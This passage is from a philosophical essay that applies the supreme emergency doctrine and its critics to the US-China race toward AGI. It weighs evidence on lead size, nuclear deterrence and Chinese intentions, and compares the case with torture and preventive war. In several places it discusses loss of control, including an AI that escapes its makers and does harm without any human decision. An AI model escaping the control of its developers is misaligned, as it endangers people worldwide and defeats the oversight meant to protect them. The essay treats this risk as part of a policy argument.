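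The Israeli philosopher Daniel Statman raises a related difficulty in *Supreme Emergencies and the Continuum Problem*. He calls permissions to defend oneself in ways that morality would otherwise forbid "special permissions." Ordinary situations, emergencies and supreme emergencies shade into one another. So if a community may kill thousands of civilians to escape a massacre, it should have some smaller special permission in a smaller emergency. It is hard to say why the permission should vanish just short of a supreme emergency.

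The same problem arises when the odds vary instead of the harm. Suppose a community may kill 1,000 civilians to prevent the certain massacre of a million of its own people. If the chance of the massacre were one in ten, one might think it could kill 100, and if the chance were one in a thousand, one. Each step looks reasonable, yet the last one allows a government to murder an innocent person over a remote danger. Noncombatant immunity is meant to prevent this ordinary weighing of harms and benefits.

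Defenders of the exemption can respond by drawing a sharp line, as Primoratz does when he says that the destruction of a people is in a class of its own. This is a form of "threshold deontology", the view that a moral rule holds until the stakes pass some very high point. Any such line treats cases just above and just below it very differently, as most speed limits and voting ages do. But as Coady points out, a leader who honestly judges that the threshold has been passed does nothing wrong under threshold deontology, so the view gives up the lasting guilt that Walzer insists on.

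### Whether every just war is an emergency

Walzer reserves the exemption for intentional killing. Neu (2014) argues in *The supreme emergency of war* that this is a mistake. Modern wars kill innocent people, and those who start them know it. Neu holds that leaders who have moral reasons to act in a way they foresee will kill innocent people are already in a supreme emergency, whether or not they intend the deaths. On his view, if supreme emergencies exist, every justifiable war is one. He does not say whether any war can be justified.

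*Even Dirtier Hands in War* reaches a similar conclusion by an opposite argument. It argues that a supreme emergency is an important example of a familiar kind of justified rights violation. Leaders must get their hands dirty in any war, and they need neither special rules nor dirtier hands in an emergency.

Statman finds national defence itself puzzling. *Moral Tragedies, Supreme Emergencies and National-Defence* describes a group that can protect itself from an aggressor only with lethal force, when the usual conditions for self-defence are not met. Most people would refuse to say that the group must give in to an evil power, but he thinks this refusal is hard to justify.

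The best reply to Neu is the doctrine of double effect. A commander who aims at a factory would be glad if the neighbours escaped, whereas one who bombs houses to break morale needs the people inside to suffer. Bellamy relies on this difference when he argues that leaders in an emergency may take greater risks with enemy civilians' lives, provided they attack only military targets. Neu can answer that the difference matters little to the neighbours. Walzer's stricter version of double effect makes foreseen killing harder to justify but does not equate it with murder.

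### Lund's defence of Walzer

Lund defends Walzer against the charge that the exemption contradicts the rest of his work. Critics say that Walzer rejects utilitarianism, realism and terrorism by non-state groups, then accepts something like all three when the danger is great enough. Bellamy presses the utilitarianism charge hardest. Walzer calls rights fundamental and says that people lose them only through their own acts, but his exemption allows German civilians to be killed in an emergency because of what their government has done.

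Lund replies that Walzer is a pluralist, who thinks that rights, consequences and the value of a shared political life all have moral weight, and that none can be reduced to the others. A pluralist can expect them to conflict in extreme cases. Walzer also doubts that abstract philosophy can settle urgent political questions, so he has less reason to want a tidy theory. Primoratz argues more simply that rejecting utilitarianism means denying that only consequences count, which Walzer can do while still giving them weight.

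The charge that the exemption amounts to realism is also weak, because realists recognise no rule that would need an exemption. Bellamy grants that the difference is clear in theory, but doubts that it changes what leaders do. He notes that Serbian leaders in the 1990s could have used Walzer's argument to justify their conduct in Bosnia and Kosovo, because they had reason to fear massacre and expulsion if they lost, however misplaced that fear was. He doesn't find this justification plausible, but objects that Walzer's doctrine lets them offer it.

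Lund's defence succeeds against the charge of inconsistency. It does less to show that the exemption is a good rule for governments to have, since a consistent doctrine with narrow conditions can still be easy to abuse. Benbaji, in *Dehumanization, Lesser Evil and the Supreme Emergency Exemption*, identifies one limit on abuse. Walzer defends the bombing as the lesser evil, and his argument does not rely on the Germans having bombed civilians first, so an enemy's crimes do not by themselves permit a government to bomb civilians.

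### What these views imply for an AI race

These philosophers were writing about killing civilians, most of them about doing so on purpose. Applying their views to the risks of a technology is an inference they might not accept.

An absolute ban on intentional killing has little bearing on most of what advocates of racing want. A government that shortens a safety test does not aim to kill anyone, so Anscombe's rule does not forbid it. She could still condemn it as reckless, but she would have to weigh the risk against the reasons for taking it. Neu's argument applies more directly. If racing foreseeably endangers innocent people, a government needs a grave justification even if it hopes nobody will be hurt.

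Primoratz's standard would exclude much of the case for racing, because Aschenbrenner fears a permanent tyranny and Primoratz does not count oppression, however terrible, as a moral disaster. But Primoratz set enslavement aside because the enslaved can still hope for freedom, and the tyranny Aschenbrenner fears would end that hope. If Aschenbrenner is right, a lasting AI dictatorship would be closer to extermination than any earlier tyranny was. Human extinction through loss of control would plainly count as a moral disaster. Primoratz would also require very strong reasons to believe that an emergency measure would prevent the disaster and that nothing else would, and neither side in the AI debate has yet given such reasons.

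Statman's continuum is the most useful to people who want to race, because it suggests that a modest wrong, such as breaking a promise to pause, needs only a modest emergency. But they would also have to say how likely the danger is and how much the measure would reduce it. Orend's excuse is of little use to them, because officials have been arguing about AI in commissions, courts and memoranda for years and cannot plausibly say that terror left them no choice.

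Coady's objection applies to companies as well as governments. He mentioned corporations to show how far the exemption might spread, but an AI company that believes its rivals will destroy the world could make the same plea as a state. Bellamy's account of the RAF suggests that governments should examine which options they are preparing. Britain's ministers had bombers for attacking cities because their predecessors had paid for them. A government that spends heavily on developing AI quickly and almost nothing on ways to verify an agreement may later find that racing is the only option its advisers can offer.

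## Whether a rival's lead would be grave and near enough

The argument for racing has to meet the doctrine's conditions of gravity and imminence. Imminence depends on how soon China might build AGI or superintelligence ahead of the United States, and gravity on whether China could then dominate a nuclear-armed country and end self-government there for good.

### Whether a lead would bring dominance

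Most accounts of a decisive strategic advantage begin with an intelligence explosion, which Rendall and colleagues say could extend beyond software to the chips AI runs on and the factories that make them. They quote William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse of the research organisation Forethought, who think a century of technological progress in a decade is likely if nobody agrees to slow down. In a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI experts, more than half gave at least even odds that technology would advance over ten times faster within five years of AI outperforming people at most tasks. A country that reached this stage first might overcome its rival's nuclear weapons, as Aschenbrenner expects, or paralyse the rival's computer networks.

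James Fearon gives the fullest reply in a chapter of Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, published by RAND. He argues that a country able to destroy some of an invader's cities is very hard to conquer, however weak its army. North Korea has 7 percent of America's population and a tiny economy, yet its nuclear weapons make it quite secure against invasion. Fearon compares a war between great powers before nuclear weapons to a wrestling match, which the stronger side could win even if it cared less. He compares a conflict between nuclear powers to an auction, in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war. If he is right, a China with far better AI might win a contest over something Americans cared little about, but it would struggle to win one over their self-government.

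AI would have to let its owner escape this auction, either by destroying the other side's nuclear weapons before they could be used or by intercepting them in flight. Destroying them first would mean hitting submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and buried stores at nearly the same time. Fearon thinks thousands of uncertain steps would have to go right in an operation that nobody can rehearse in full. Suppose a strike needed 1,000 independent steps, each 99.9 percent reliable. All of them would succeed only about 37 percent of the time. This calculation exaggerates the difficulty, because a real attacker would build in spares. But the attacker could not fully check its reliability figures, and a single surviving submarine can destroy many cities. The defender could also add decoys, or move its submarines to a large lake such as Superior or Baikal, where enemy ships could not follow.

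Fearon thinks perfect missile defence is even less likely. Missiles that change course unpredictably are hard to intercept, cheap decoys multiply the targets, and a country facing perfect missile defences could deliver its bombs some other way. Smugglers bring huge quantities of drugs across well-guarded borders, and Ukraine smuggled attack drones deep into Russia to hit its airfields. Russia has built Poseidon, a long-range nuclear torpedo, partly because it worried about American missile defences.

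A country can defend its nuclear command systems against cyberattack by physically disconnecting them from outside networks and protecting the remaining radio links with codes printed on paper. Even a successful cyberattack would probably disable the weapons only for a while, so the attacker would still have to destroy them or overthrow the government. Fearon is less confident about conventional war. An AI that found every intrusion into its own side's networks while disabling the enemy's could give conventional forces a large advantage, at least briefly. He does not know whether this is realistic.

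He concedes that AI able to brainwash or blackmail the people who control a country's weapons would defeat all these precautions. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2026 preprint by Kobi Hackenburg and others that found AI systems more persuasive than expert humans. Persuading people better than experts do is still far from controlling a submarine commander, whose orders, colleagues and procedures help hold him to his duty.

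Rendall and colleagues reply to Fearon's wider scepticism about superintelligence that a threat can be hard to imagine without being improbable. They compare people guessing whether a superintelligence could disarm a nuclear power to gorillas wondering how humans might defeat them. But the comparison implies only that people cannot judge, which is no reason to expect dominance. Fearon also argues that if superintelligence had almost unlimited powers, no system of accountability would be strong enough for people to trust even their own government with them, so racing to get them first would make little sense.

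It also takes time to turn better AI into better weapons. Even if a machine designs an excellent drone swarm, people must still build factories, settle thousands of details, deal with offices that want different things and train units to use it. Fearon suspects that the largest military effects will go to whichever country uses AI to make its arms industry more efficient. This is mixed news for the United States. Ferguson (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, says that China is ahead in electricity generation and in how fast it builds data centres, and has a near monopoly on gallium and germanium. He also notes that China has far fewer nuclear missiles than the United States, so China would have a larger arsenal to overcome if it led in AI than the United States would if it led.

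Slow diffusion hinders the defender as well as the attacker. A navy needs years to find new hiding places for its submarines, and Fearon's countermeasures depend on governments noticing the danger and acting in time. His case is therefore strongest against a rival that advances over several years and weakest against one that makes decades of progress in a year or two. Even then, air gaps and decoys are much easier to make than a worldwide system for hunting submarines.

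Spies could shorten any lead too. The United States had the only atomic bombs from 1945 until 1949, when the Soviet Union tested one with the help of stolen designs, although the United States had tried hard to keep them secret. AI laboratories guard their work less well. Ferguson uses those four years as an imperfect analogy for the present and calls American restraint during them striking. An advocate of racing would answer that nobody should count on similar restraint from Beijing, but spying could shorten a Chinese lead as well.

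Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, has described a different danger. He told an interviewer that "if we don't win in AI, then it's game over", and Ferguson reports that he said the ultimate threat was a germ ten times worse than Covid that somebody might create using biological data. That could kill millions, so it would easily meet Walzer's standard of gravity. But the danger comes from small groups with access to a capable model, and would exist whichever country was ahead. Fearon also thinks that the spread of such weapons deserves more attention than conquest by a country with better AI.

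### Domination without mass killing

If Fearon is wrong and China gains a decisive strategic advantage, the outcome Aschenbrenner stresses is permanent tyranny rather than massacre. Walzer's writings can support either side on whether that is grave enough to count as a supreme emergency.

His treatment of Britain supports the case for racing, because a Nazi victory would probably have meant conquest for the British, not extermination. So does his later concern with whether a community can go on, since conquerors could end a community without mass killing by breaking up its institutions and controlling what its children learned.

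Walzer's judgement about Britain depended on the nature of the Nazi regime, whose victory threatened decent life everywhere. An advocate of an all-out race could cite the United States' 2021 declaration that China's treatment of the Uyghurs was genocide. But the Chinese government has spent decades trading with other countries without trying to conquer most of them. The advocate would have to show that China would treat defeated Americans as it has treated the Uyghurs, which Aschenbrenner does not claim to know.

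Foreign domination also comes in degrees. After its defeat in 1944, Finland gave up territory and let Moscow limit its foreign policy for decades, but it kept its parliament and its elections. Few people would say that Finland's position in the 1950s could have justified bombing civilians. Poland suffered much worse, with no state of its own between 1795 and 1918, yet the Polish language and nation survived to rebuild one. If a supreme emergency requires a threat to a community's survival, even long foreign rule may not qualify.

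Aschenbrenner would answer that robot forces and constant surveillance could prevent a recovery like Poland's. Rendall and colleagues consider the fear of lasting totalitarian rule reasonable because superintelligence would be so useful for coercion and manipulation, though they add that an American monopoly could produce dictators at home. Permanent totalitarian rule would plausibly meet Walzer's standard. The argument therefore depends on two predictions about technology, that AI could defeat a nuclear power and that it could hold down a large and hostile population indefinitely.

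If Fearon is mostly right, China could use a lead in AI to gain markets, push American forces out of parts of Asia and perhaps take Taiwan, but it could not govern the United States. Taiwan's people would have a far better claim than Americans to be facing a supreme emergency, because a Chinese victory could end Taiwan's self-government. Americans may have strong reasons to defend Taiwan, and Walzer allows a just war on behalf of others, but that is a separate argument from the one about American survival.

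### How near AGI is

Forecasts of AGI differ by decades, partly because people use the word for different things. Eddy Keming Chen and three co-authors argued in *Nature* in 2026 that AI already has human-level intelligence. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI researcher, predicts in his chapter of Kreps and colleagues that AI will be able to do most economically valuable computer work by 2027. Chan and colleagues mention extrapolations to mid-2028. Ferguson cites Pablo Duran Steinman, who does not expect AI to be able to work alone for several weeks and solve novel problems until around 2031.

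Surveys of experts have given later dates. In the 2023 survey, the combined estimate was a 50 percent chance that AI could outperform people at nearly all tasks by 2047. Rendall and colleagues say that expected timelines have since shortened quickly and that many people expect AGI within a decade. Ferguson mentions a narrower forecast from the prediction site Metaculus, where the median date for language models beating the best human forecasters is June 2027.

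AGI could plausibly arrive within a few years, and a government would be foolish to ignore that. But Walzer's condition concerns the danger to the community, and AGI's arrival is only one step towards it. Most of these forecasts don't cover which country will be first. An American company that built AGI in 2028 would not create the danger Aschenbrenner fears, although it might create the danger of losing control that worries Yudkowsky. A forecast would show an imminent threat from a rival only if it predicted that China would get there first, and soon. Ferguson, who is deeply worried about the race, thinks the United States is likely to reach both AGI and superintelligence before China.

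### The size of the American lead

Several groups estimated the gap between American and Chinese models in 2026, and most put it at six to nine months. The US government's testing body, CAISI (2026), evaluated the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro in April and found it about eight months behind the frontier. CAISI later judged that GLM-5.2, from the Beijing company Z.ai, was probably the best model with freely downloadable weights when it came out, but still behind the leading American models. Barry's analysis for the research group Epoch AI, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, put GLM-5.2's successor, GLM-5.3, six to seven months behind on hacking and computer security.

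In October, Bloomberg Intelligence analyst Robert Lea found a much smaller gap. According to The Straits Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains*, the best Chinese model, from DeepSeek, scored 81.1 on a set of tests called LiveBench, against 83.4 for Anthropic's. That put it 3 percent behind, down from 15 percent earlier in the year, though only three of the top 15 models were Chinese. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reported a much wider gap in late November on the Artificial Analysis index, where the leading Chinese model scored 47 points and the leading American one 65. Scores on different tests are hard to compare, and a 3 percent difference on one of them may represent many months of work if the last few points are the hardest to gain.

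The true lead may be longer than these comparisons suggest, because they use models' release dates. ChinaTalk notes that OpenAI and Anthropic often keep their best systems in-house for months, whereas Chinese laboratories tend to release theirs quickly. It therefore adds about two months to Epoch's average of seven, for a total of about nine. The gap may also be widening again. Tom's Hardware reports that the US Commerce Department has tightened its rules on renting chips to Chinese customers in other Asian countries, and that Z.ai has reportedly delayed its releases for lack of chips. Tom's Hardware expects Chinese models to fall up to nine months behind, partly because American companies have made it harder to train on their models' outputs.

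How China keeps up matters as much as how far behind it is. ChinaTalk relies on an estimate by the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, that the top American laboratories have about 16 times as much computing power as the Chinese ones. On past trends, this should give the Americans a lead of about 13 months, but Chinese laboratories make up about half of that by training on American models' outputs. They also benefit from stolen secrets and from training materials that become much cheaper after a few months. ChinaTalk compares them to a cyclist riding in another's slipstream.

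The small gap is a reason for alarm because one theft or American mistake could erase much of a lead of seven or nine months, and in an intelligence explosion even a few months might be decisive. But if a country with a sixteenth of the computing power can stay within nine months of the leader, leaders have trouble keeping their advantages to themselves, and China would probably have the same trouble if it were ahead. American laboratories could study its models, hire its researchers and test its ideas with far more chips, so a Chinese lead might last only months.

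Catching up is also easier than taking the lead, because a follower can copy the leader. A Chinese laboratory that drew level could no longer do this, and its shortage of chips would matter more. The main reason to worry despite this is that an intelligence explosion could quickly widen a small early lead. According to ChinaTalk, Chinese laboratories are closest to American ones in writing software, the skill AI would use to build its successors. But an explosion is more likely to begin in America, which has far more computing power, unless progress comes to depend much less on chips.

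The gap is also shorter than the one to three years that Aschenbrenner's comparison with the Gulf War depends on. According to Ferguson, Anthropic urged policymakers in May 2026 to "lock in a 12-24 month lead" by 2028, and called such a lead enormously advantageous. Anthropic therefore presumably thinks the United States does not yet have a 12-month lead. China is not ahead in any of the estimates above.

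### Whether China is racing to superintelligence

Rendall and colleagues, writing in October 2026, say that China does not yet appear to be trying to beat the United States to superintelligence, at least judging by its public words and actions. They see neither the secrecy nor the controls on technology that marked the nuclear arms race. They quote the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who says the story of a Chinese race to superintelligence and lasting dominance "is almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". They suspect that some of these people believe the story, while others may be exaggerating the threat, and note that much of the lobbying comes from technology companies. They also doubt that the United States has raced consistently, since it has allowed Nvidia to sell its powerful H200 chips to China under certain conditions.

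A Wall Street Journal report, republished by Mint (2026) in September, gives evidence for both sides. Engineers at leading Chinese laboratories said they were still months or more behind, and some considered an existential threat distant. Zilan Qian of the Oxford China Policy Lab said that people in American laboratories may see more dangerous things because their models are more advanced. Officials and companies mainly wanted to catch up, and Xi has said that AI must always remain under human control.

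But Beijing also rejected American calls to slow down, and a senior official described AI as the main battleground of China's rivalry with the United States. When Anthropic announced Mythos, a model that can find security flaws by itself, the Chinese government urged its companies to match it. Z.ai said in August that it had matched Mythos, although Barry's analysis suggests its models still trailed the best American ones on cyber tasks. In July Z.ai's co-founder Tang Jie told employees that the company would spend the next two years on AI that can improve itself. He called this the "Touch High Project" and promised billions of dollars for safety research alongside it. Mint reports that other Chinese companies also name AGI as their goal.

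Tang's plan is the clearest sign that somebody in China is aiming at an intelligence explosion. But it is a company's plan, and CAISI puts Z.ai's revenue for all of 2025 at $105 million, which is tiny compared with what American laboratories spend. Z.ai's market value has since risen sharply, reaching $65 billion by July 2026, and Beijing could decide to back the plan with public money and scarce chips. On the evidence so far, China is more likely to be trying hard not to fall behind than expecting to win everything by arriving first. But a government that only wants to keep up will also aim at superintelligence if it thinks its rival is about to build it. Rendall and colleagues worry that American talk of a race could push China into one.

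### What would show that the conditions were met

Countries could test part of the claim that a rival's lead would be grave on their own forces. The US Navy could try to track its own missile submarines with the best available AI while their crews tried their best to hide. If it followed all of them for months, Fearon's confidence in submarines would look misplaced. Countries could also test missile defence against a large salvo with realistic decoys. A government that found such weaknesses would have good reason to change how it hides its weapons, whether or not it also raced. Evidence that a rival was turning faster research into fielded weapons, and not only into better test scores, would further strengthen the claim.

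Anyone making the argument would also need evidence about the rival's intentions, because dominance alone does not meet Walzer's standard. A demand that America disarm or accept foreign control of its government would be strong evidence, but a demand for better trading terms or an American withdrawal from a base in Asia would not.

The clearest sign of imminence would be a Chinese model that beat the best American systems, including those kept in-house, and stayed ahead after Chinese laboratories had lost access to American outputs. A sharp fall in the American advantage in computing power would matter too. Ferguson thinks China might gain control of Taiwan's chip factories without an invasion, perhaps by claiming the right to collect customs duties on the island's imports, and that would give it the advanced chips it lacks. Other signs would be a Chinese laboratory whose AI did most of its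 own research at an accelerating pace, or leading Chinese researchers who stopped publishing while the state moved chips into a single secret project.

Some of these would be hard to see. Rendall and colleagues note that nobody can count AI the way they count planes or missiles, and that tests of its abilities are imprecise. In Kreps and colleagues, Brundage doubts that external signals alone could show what a country uses its computing power for. He suggests accounting for most of the world's advanced chips, so that the amount whose use is unknown is small enough to tolerate. Sarah Kreps, a political scientist, argues in the same volume that the long uncertain period before AGI is itself dangerous, because governments may misjudge their rivals' progress.

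Fears of a rival's lead have been mistaken before. In the late 1950s, many American politicians sincerely feared that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles, and John F. Kennedy campaigned on this "missile gap" in 1960. By September 1961, with the help of satellite photographs, American intelligence had cut its estimate of Soviet launchers to between 10 and 25, fewer than the United States had.

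## Whether a wartime exception can justify a peacetime technology programme

Even a government with good evidence of a grave and approaching danger would also have difficulty invoking Walzer's doctrine, because he wrote it for countries at war, and the United States and China are at peace. By 1940, Britain had seen Germany attack its neighbours and knew how it treated the ones it defeated. An advocate of racing has to infer what China would do with a lead in AI, mostly from how its government behaves at home.

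The wrongs also differ. Bomber Command killed civilians deliberately, but a government that shortens a safety test creates a risk that usually kills nobody, so the measure is easier to defend when the risk is small. However, the RAF endangered German civilians, whereas a government that builds unsafe AI endangers its own citizens and billions of people abroad. Its own citizens can vote, and in peacetime their legislature normally has time to debate the risk and change the rules openly, which leaves less reason to break them. People in Brazil or Kenya have no vote on an American safety test, which puts them in much the same position as the Norwegians in Churchill's plan for the minefields.

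Walzer also thinks the danger has to come from the enemy. Henry Stimson, the American secretary of war, defended the atomic bombing of Japan as a way to avoid an invasion that Truman's advisers thought might cause a million more American casualties. Walzer answers that the British in 1940 could say the Germans would win and impose their rule if Britain did not bomb. Stimson's argument amounted to "if we don't do x, we will do y", because the Americans themselves were burning Japanese cities and insisting on unconditional surrender. A government that lacks time for safety tests because it set the pace itself is closer to the Americans of 1945 than to the British of 1940.

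### Nuclear deterrence as a standing emergency

Walzer extended the doctrine to peacetime once, in his chapter on nuclear deterrence. During the Cold War the United States and the Soviet Union each threatened to destroy the other's cities if attacked. Walzer thinks this was immoral even though the threats killed nobody. He compares it to a state that tries to prevent murder by threatening to kill the family and friends of every murderer. We would condemn the police running this scheme even if they never killed anyone, because they had committed themselves to doing it. He adds that handing the decision to a computer would not make the scheme acceptable, since the people who designed the program would have planned the killing.

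The Protestant theologian Paul Ramsey compared deterrence to tying a baby to the front bumper of every car so that people drive carefully. Walzer thinks the comparison misses why people tolerate deterrence. The babies would suffer terribly, whereas American and Soviet civilians, though hostages, led normal lives and seldom thought about their situation. People could live just as easily with a dangerous AI programme until something went wrong, so their calm would be weak evidence that the risk was acceptable.

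Walzer defended nuclear deterrence by considering what would happen to a country without it. In an ordinary war, a country that keeps the rules may put itself at a disadvantage, but it can usually compensate in some other way. A country without nuclear weapons is at an absolute disadvantage against an enemy willing to use them, and is exposed to blackmail and foreign domination. Walzer considered Stalinism a great evil, but his argument did not depend on that. He thought it was enough that surrender would cost a nation the values central to its independence. He concluded that "supreme emergency has become a permanent condition", and that deterrence was a bad way of coping with it, though there might be no practical substitute.

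This is the best support for racing in Walzer's book. It does not require a war, proof that the rival means to attack, or a regime as bad as Hitler's. Aschenbrenner's claim that a country can make up for being behind in stealth aircraft but not in superintelligence closely follows Walzer's contrast between partial and absolute disadvantages.

But Walzer permitted the threat of nuclear attack because it might prevent such an attack. Accidents aside, a nuclear warhead stays in its silo until somebody decides to launch it. An AI that escaped its makers' control could do harm without any such decision, so a country runs that risk just by building one that might escape. Walzer also doubted that anyone believed the slogan "Better dead than Red". He thought deterrence was attractive because it seemed able to prevent both nuclear war and Soviet domination. The officials whom Hendrycks, Schmidt and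 Wang imagine gambling on loss of control would be acting on the slogan that Walzer doubted anyone believed.

Walzer also attached a duty to the permission. He wrote that supreme emergency is "never a stable position" and that governments must look for ways out, even if this means taking risks. Henry Shue (2004), in *Liberalism*, uses this duty to criticise Walzer's defence of nuclear deterrence. Shue agrees that leaders should take risks to make deterrence unnecessary, but rejects Walzer's willingness to settle for coping with a supposedly permanent emergency. He regards the defence as one of the most comprehensive attempts to reconcile deterrence with liberal principles, but argues that it fails.

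Much depends on which of Walzer's positions one follows. If coping with the danger is enough, a government is excused for keeping its weapons as long as its rivals keep theirs. If the duty to escape the danger comes first, it is excused only while it is honestly trying to make the weapons unnecessary. Applied to AI, the second position would let a country keep pace with its rival only if it also worked hard on an agreement and accepted some risk that the rival would cheat. Aschenbrenner would offer China a deal only after America had clearly won, which postpones the escape until after victory.

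Other writers on deterrence reached similar conditions. Sagan's *Just and Unjust Nuclear Deterrence* recalls that in 1983 the American Catholic bishops gave it a "strictly conditional acceptance" as a "transitional strategy" on the way to disarmament. Jeff McMahan's *Deterrence and Deontology* (1985) rejects the simplest argument against the policy, that it must be wrong because it requires an intention to commit mass murder. According to Bass's *Just and Unjust Proliferation* (2020), McMahan proposed an objection that also depends on how likely the weapons are to be used. This version fits AI better, because the people who build it do not intend mass murder but may still be taking an enormous risk with other people's lives.

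Bass examines six arguments that governments have used for acquiring nuclear weapons, and finds self-defence and supreme emergency the most convincing. He says most states that use these arguments do not meet the conditions. In his view, the least bad new nuclear state would be defending itself against a radical enemy after exhausting its reasonable conventional and diplomatic options. It would be accountable to its own people, never use the weapons for blackmail or gain, avoid destabilising deployments, and work to settle its conflicts so that it could disarm quickly. He wants the leaders of Pakistan and Israel, for instance, to have to show that they have tried every practical route to peace. An AI programme could meet a similar standard, but a programme whose stated purpose is dominance, as in Hegseth's memorandum, does not.

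David Hendrickson argues in *In Defense of Realism* that Walzer begins by rejecting realism but ends by accepting its central claim, that a state may do whatever its survival requires. Realists had long known that this claim invites abuse, because states tend to treat any loss of security as a threat to survival. Walzer limited the abuse by confining his exception to rare moments in war. A permanent emergency removes that limit, and governments at peace then have every reason to present lesser dangers as threats to survival.

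### Dangers that nobody intends

An AI race requires an enemy, but the danger of losing control of AI does not, at least at first. In 2009 the Swedish philosopher Per Sandin asked whether the supreme emergency doctrine could cover dangers that involve no enemy. In his example, poor farmers live so close to their pigs and ducks that a deadly new flu virus emerges among them. The farmers do not know this, and there is no time to explain. Outsiders can stop a pandemic only by isolating them or forcing them to take drugs whose side effects sometimes kill.

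Sandin thinks Walzer's doctrine can be extended to this case, because a virus can destroy a community as an army can. But he doubts that the extended doctrine is defensible, because it gives so much weight to the survival of communities. It might allow a government to save its own small community by a measure that killed far more people, as long as the deaths were spread so thinly across the world that no other community was destroyed.

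Sandin's other worry is that leaders in an emergency are badly placed to judge whether their measures would bring about an even worse disaster, which is the only limit Walzer sets on such measures. Before the first atomic test, physicists on the Manhattan Project seriously considered whether the bomb might set off a chain reaction through the whole atmosphere, and calculated that it could not. Sandin asks what would have followed if they had been wrong. Nobody can yet do an equivalent calculation for superintelligence, and many of the people building it warn about it. Since Walzer considers the destruction of humanity worse than the loss of any community, a serious chance of extinction would rule out racing even for a country that really did face conquest.

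Loss of control, like climate change, is a danger that people cause without meaning to. Sandin mentions this kind of danger only in passing, but he notes that the people who cause it may still be to blame. AI developers know far more about the risk than his farmers know about their virus, and they chose to take that risk. Restricting the developers is therefore much easier to justify than force-feeding the farmers, and it may not need an emergency at all.

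Tom Sorell extends emergency reasoning well beyond war. He argues that public emergencies, including disorder, crime and terrorism, can justify acts that would normally be wrong, and that a government can accept this without giving up liberal politics. He had earlier warned that an emergency can become a "moral black hole" in which ordinary morality collapses, so preventing one may itself justify unusual measures. Sandin and Wester (2009), in *The moral black hole*, reply that natural disasters seldom cause such a collapse, because most people neither panic nor become unusually selfish, and looting and price gouging are rare.

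Sandin and Wester add that an argument from the mere possibility of collapse runs into the problems of Pascal's Wager, Blaise Pascal's case for believing in God because any chance of an infinite reward outweighs any finite sacrifice. Some arguments for an AI race have this form. They treat permanent tyranny as an infinite loss, so that even a tiny chance of it justifies any measure. But treating extinction the same way would justify bombing every data centre in the world, including those of the country racing to prevent tyranny. Large stakes cannot settle the question without estimates of how likely each disaster is.

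### Torture after 2001

After the attacks of September 2001, lawyers and philosophers argued over whether officials could torture a suspect to prevent another attack. The debate is a useful precedent because it concerned what a government may do outside battle to people in its power, and because the participants had to say how an exception would work in law. Calo (2009) surveys their proposals in *Torture, Necessity, and Supreme Emergency*.

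Richard Posner, a federal judge, argued that officials have a moral duty higher than their legal one when torture is the only way to prevent thousands of deaths. Alan Dershowitz, a Harvard law professor, proposed warrants that would make some torture lawful in advance. John Parry and Welsh White wanted torture to remain a crime, but would have let an interrogator on trial plead necessity.

Their opponents thought the ban had to hold in all circumstances. Jeremy Waldron called it an archetype of the spirit of the law, meaning that weakening it would damage much else. Christopher Kutz made a narrower argument. He accepted that necessity can override some rights, but argued that criminal lawyers were wrong to assume it can override all of them.

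Calo prefers Walzer's position that an extreme situation may require an official to break the law, but that the law does not excuse the official for doing so. He says that those who would never allow an exception take necessity too lightly, and that those who would write one into the law take the legal order too lightly.

The same choices arise over AI. Hegseth's Barrier Removal Board is closer to Dershowitz's warrants than to Walzer's approach, because it waives requirements in advance and leaves nobody to answer for a broken rule. Under Walzer's approach, an official who secretly skipped a legally required safety test would have to disclose it and face the penalty. Hardly anyone who wants to race has suggested this. On Kutz's distinction, necessity can often override property rights, so it could justify requisitioning a company's computers during a crisis. Exposing strangers to a serious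 chance of death overrides rights much closer to those he wanted to protect.

The story of the captured terrorist, which Shue called dreamland, also has features that the AI case lacks. The bomb already exists, the deadline is hours away, and officials mistreat the person who planted it. No rival has built a superintelligence yet, nobody knows when one will, and a reckless programme endangers people who have done nothing wrong.

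### Preventive war

States have fought preventive wars to stop a rival from becoming too strong, before it had attacked or even decided to. The philosopher Francis Bacon gave the classic defence in the early 17th century, advising rulers to make sure that no neighbour grew, by conquest or by trade, until it was better able to harm them. Those who agreed with him thought a state would lose less by fighting early than by waiting to fight a stronger enemy.

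Their favourite example was the War of the Spanish Succession. In 1700 the king of Spain died without an heir, and the throne went to a grandson of Louis XIV, the aggressive king of France. Louis refused to rule out a union of the two kingdoms, and an alliance led by Britain went to war to prevent it. Half a century later the Swiss jurist Emmerich de Vattel used the case to justify force against an ambitious neighbour that is about to gain formidable power and will not give guarantees, though he admitted that the allies had probably been too suspicious.

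The argument for an emergency over China is close to Vattel's test, with AGI in place of the Spanish throne. Walzer rejects Vattel's test. Countries gain and lose power all the time, so a rule that allowed war whenever the balance shifted would allow war constantly. He requires a "sufficient threat", meaning a manifest intent to injure, active preparation that makes the intent dangerous, and a situation in which waiting would greatly increase the risk. Leaders' boasts do not count, and neither do the military preparations of an ordinary arms race, unless those preparations break some agreed limit.

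He thinks Israel met this test in June 1967. Over the previous three weeks Egypt had massed troops in Sinai, expelled the United Nations force there and closed the Straits of Tiran to Israeli ships. Its president had also announced that he would aim to destroy Israel if war came. Neither China's spending on AI nor Tang Jie's plan for AI that improves itself is comparable to these actions and this threat.

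Precedents from the nuclear age support the same conclusion. Bass recalls that American officials considered attacking China's nuclear programme before it produced a bomb in 1964. They held back, and China has never used the weapon. The strategist Bernard Brodie, who developed the idea of nuclear deterrence, rejected preventive nuclear war because it would kill millions "on the inherently unprovable assumption that our safety requires it".

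The comparison with preventive war is limited, because a country that builds AI faster attacks nobody. Walzer thought that if France and Spain drew together, Britain should have formed a closer alliance with Austria and waited to see what Louis did. Investing more in research is a similar response. The objections to preventive war apply mainly to measures that harm people because of what a rival might do later, such as sabotage and air strikes.

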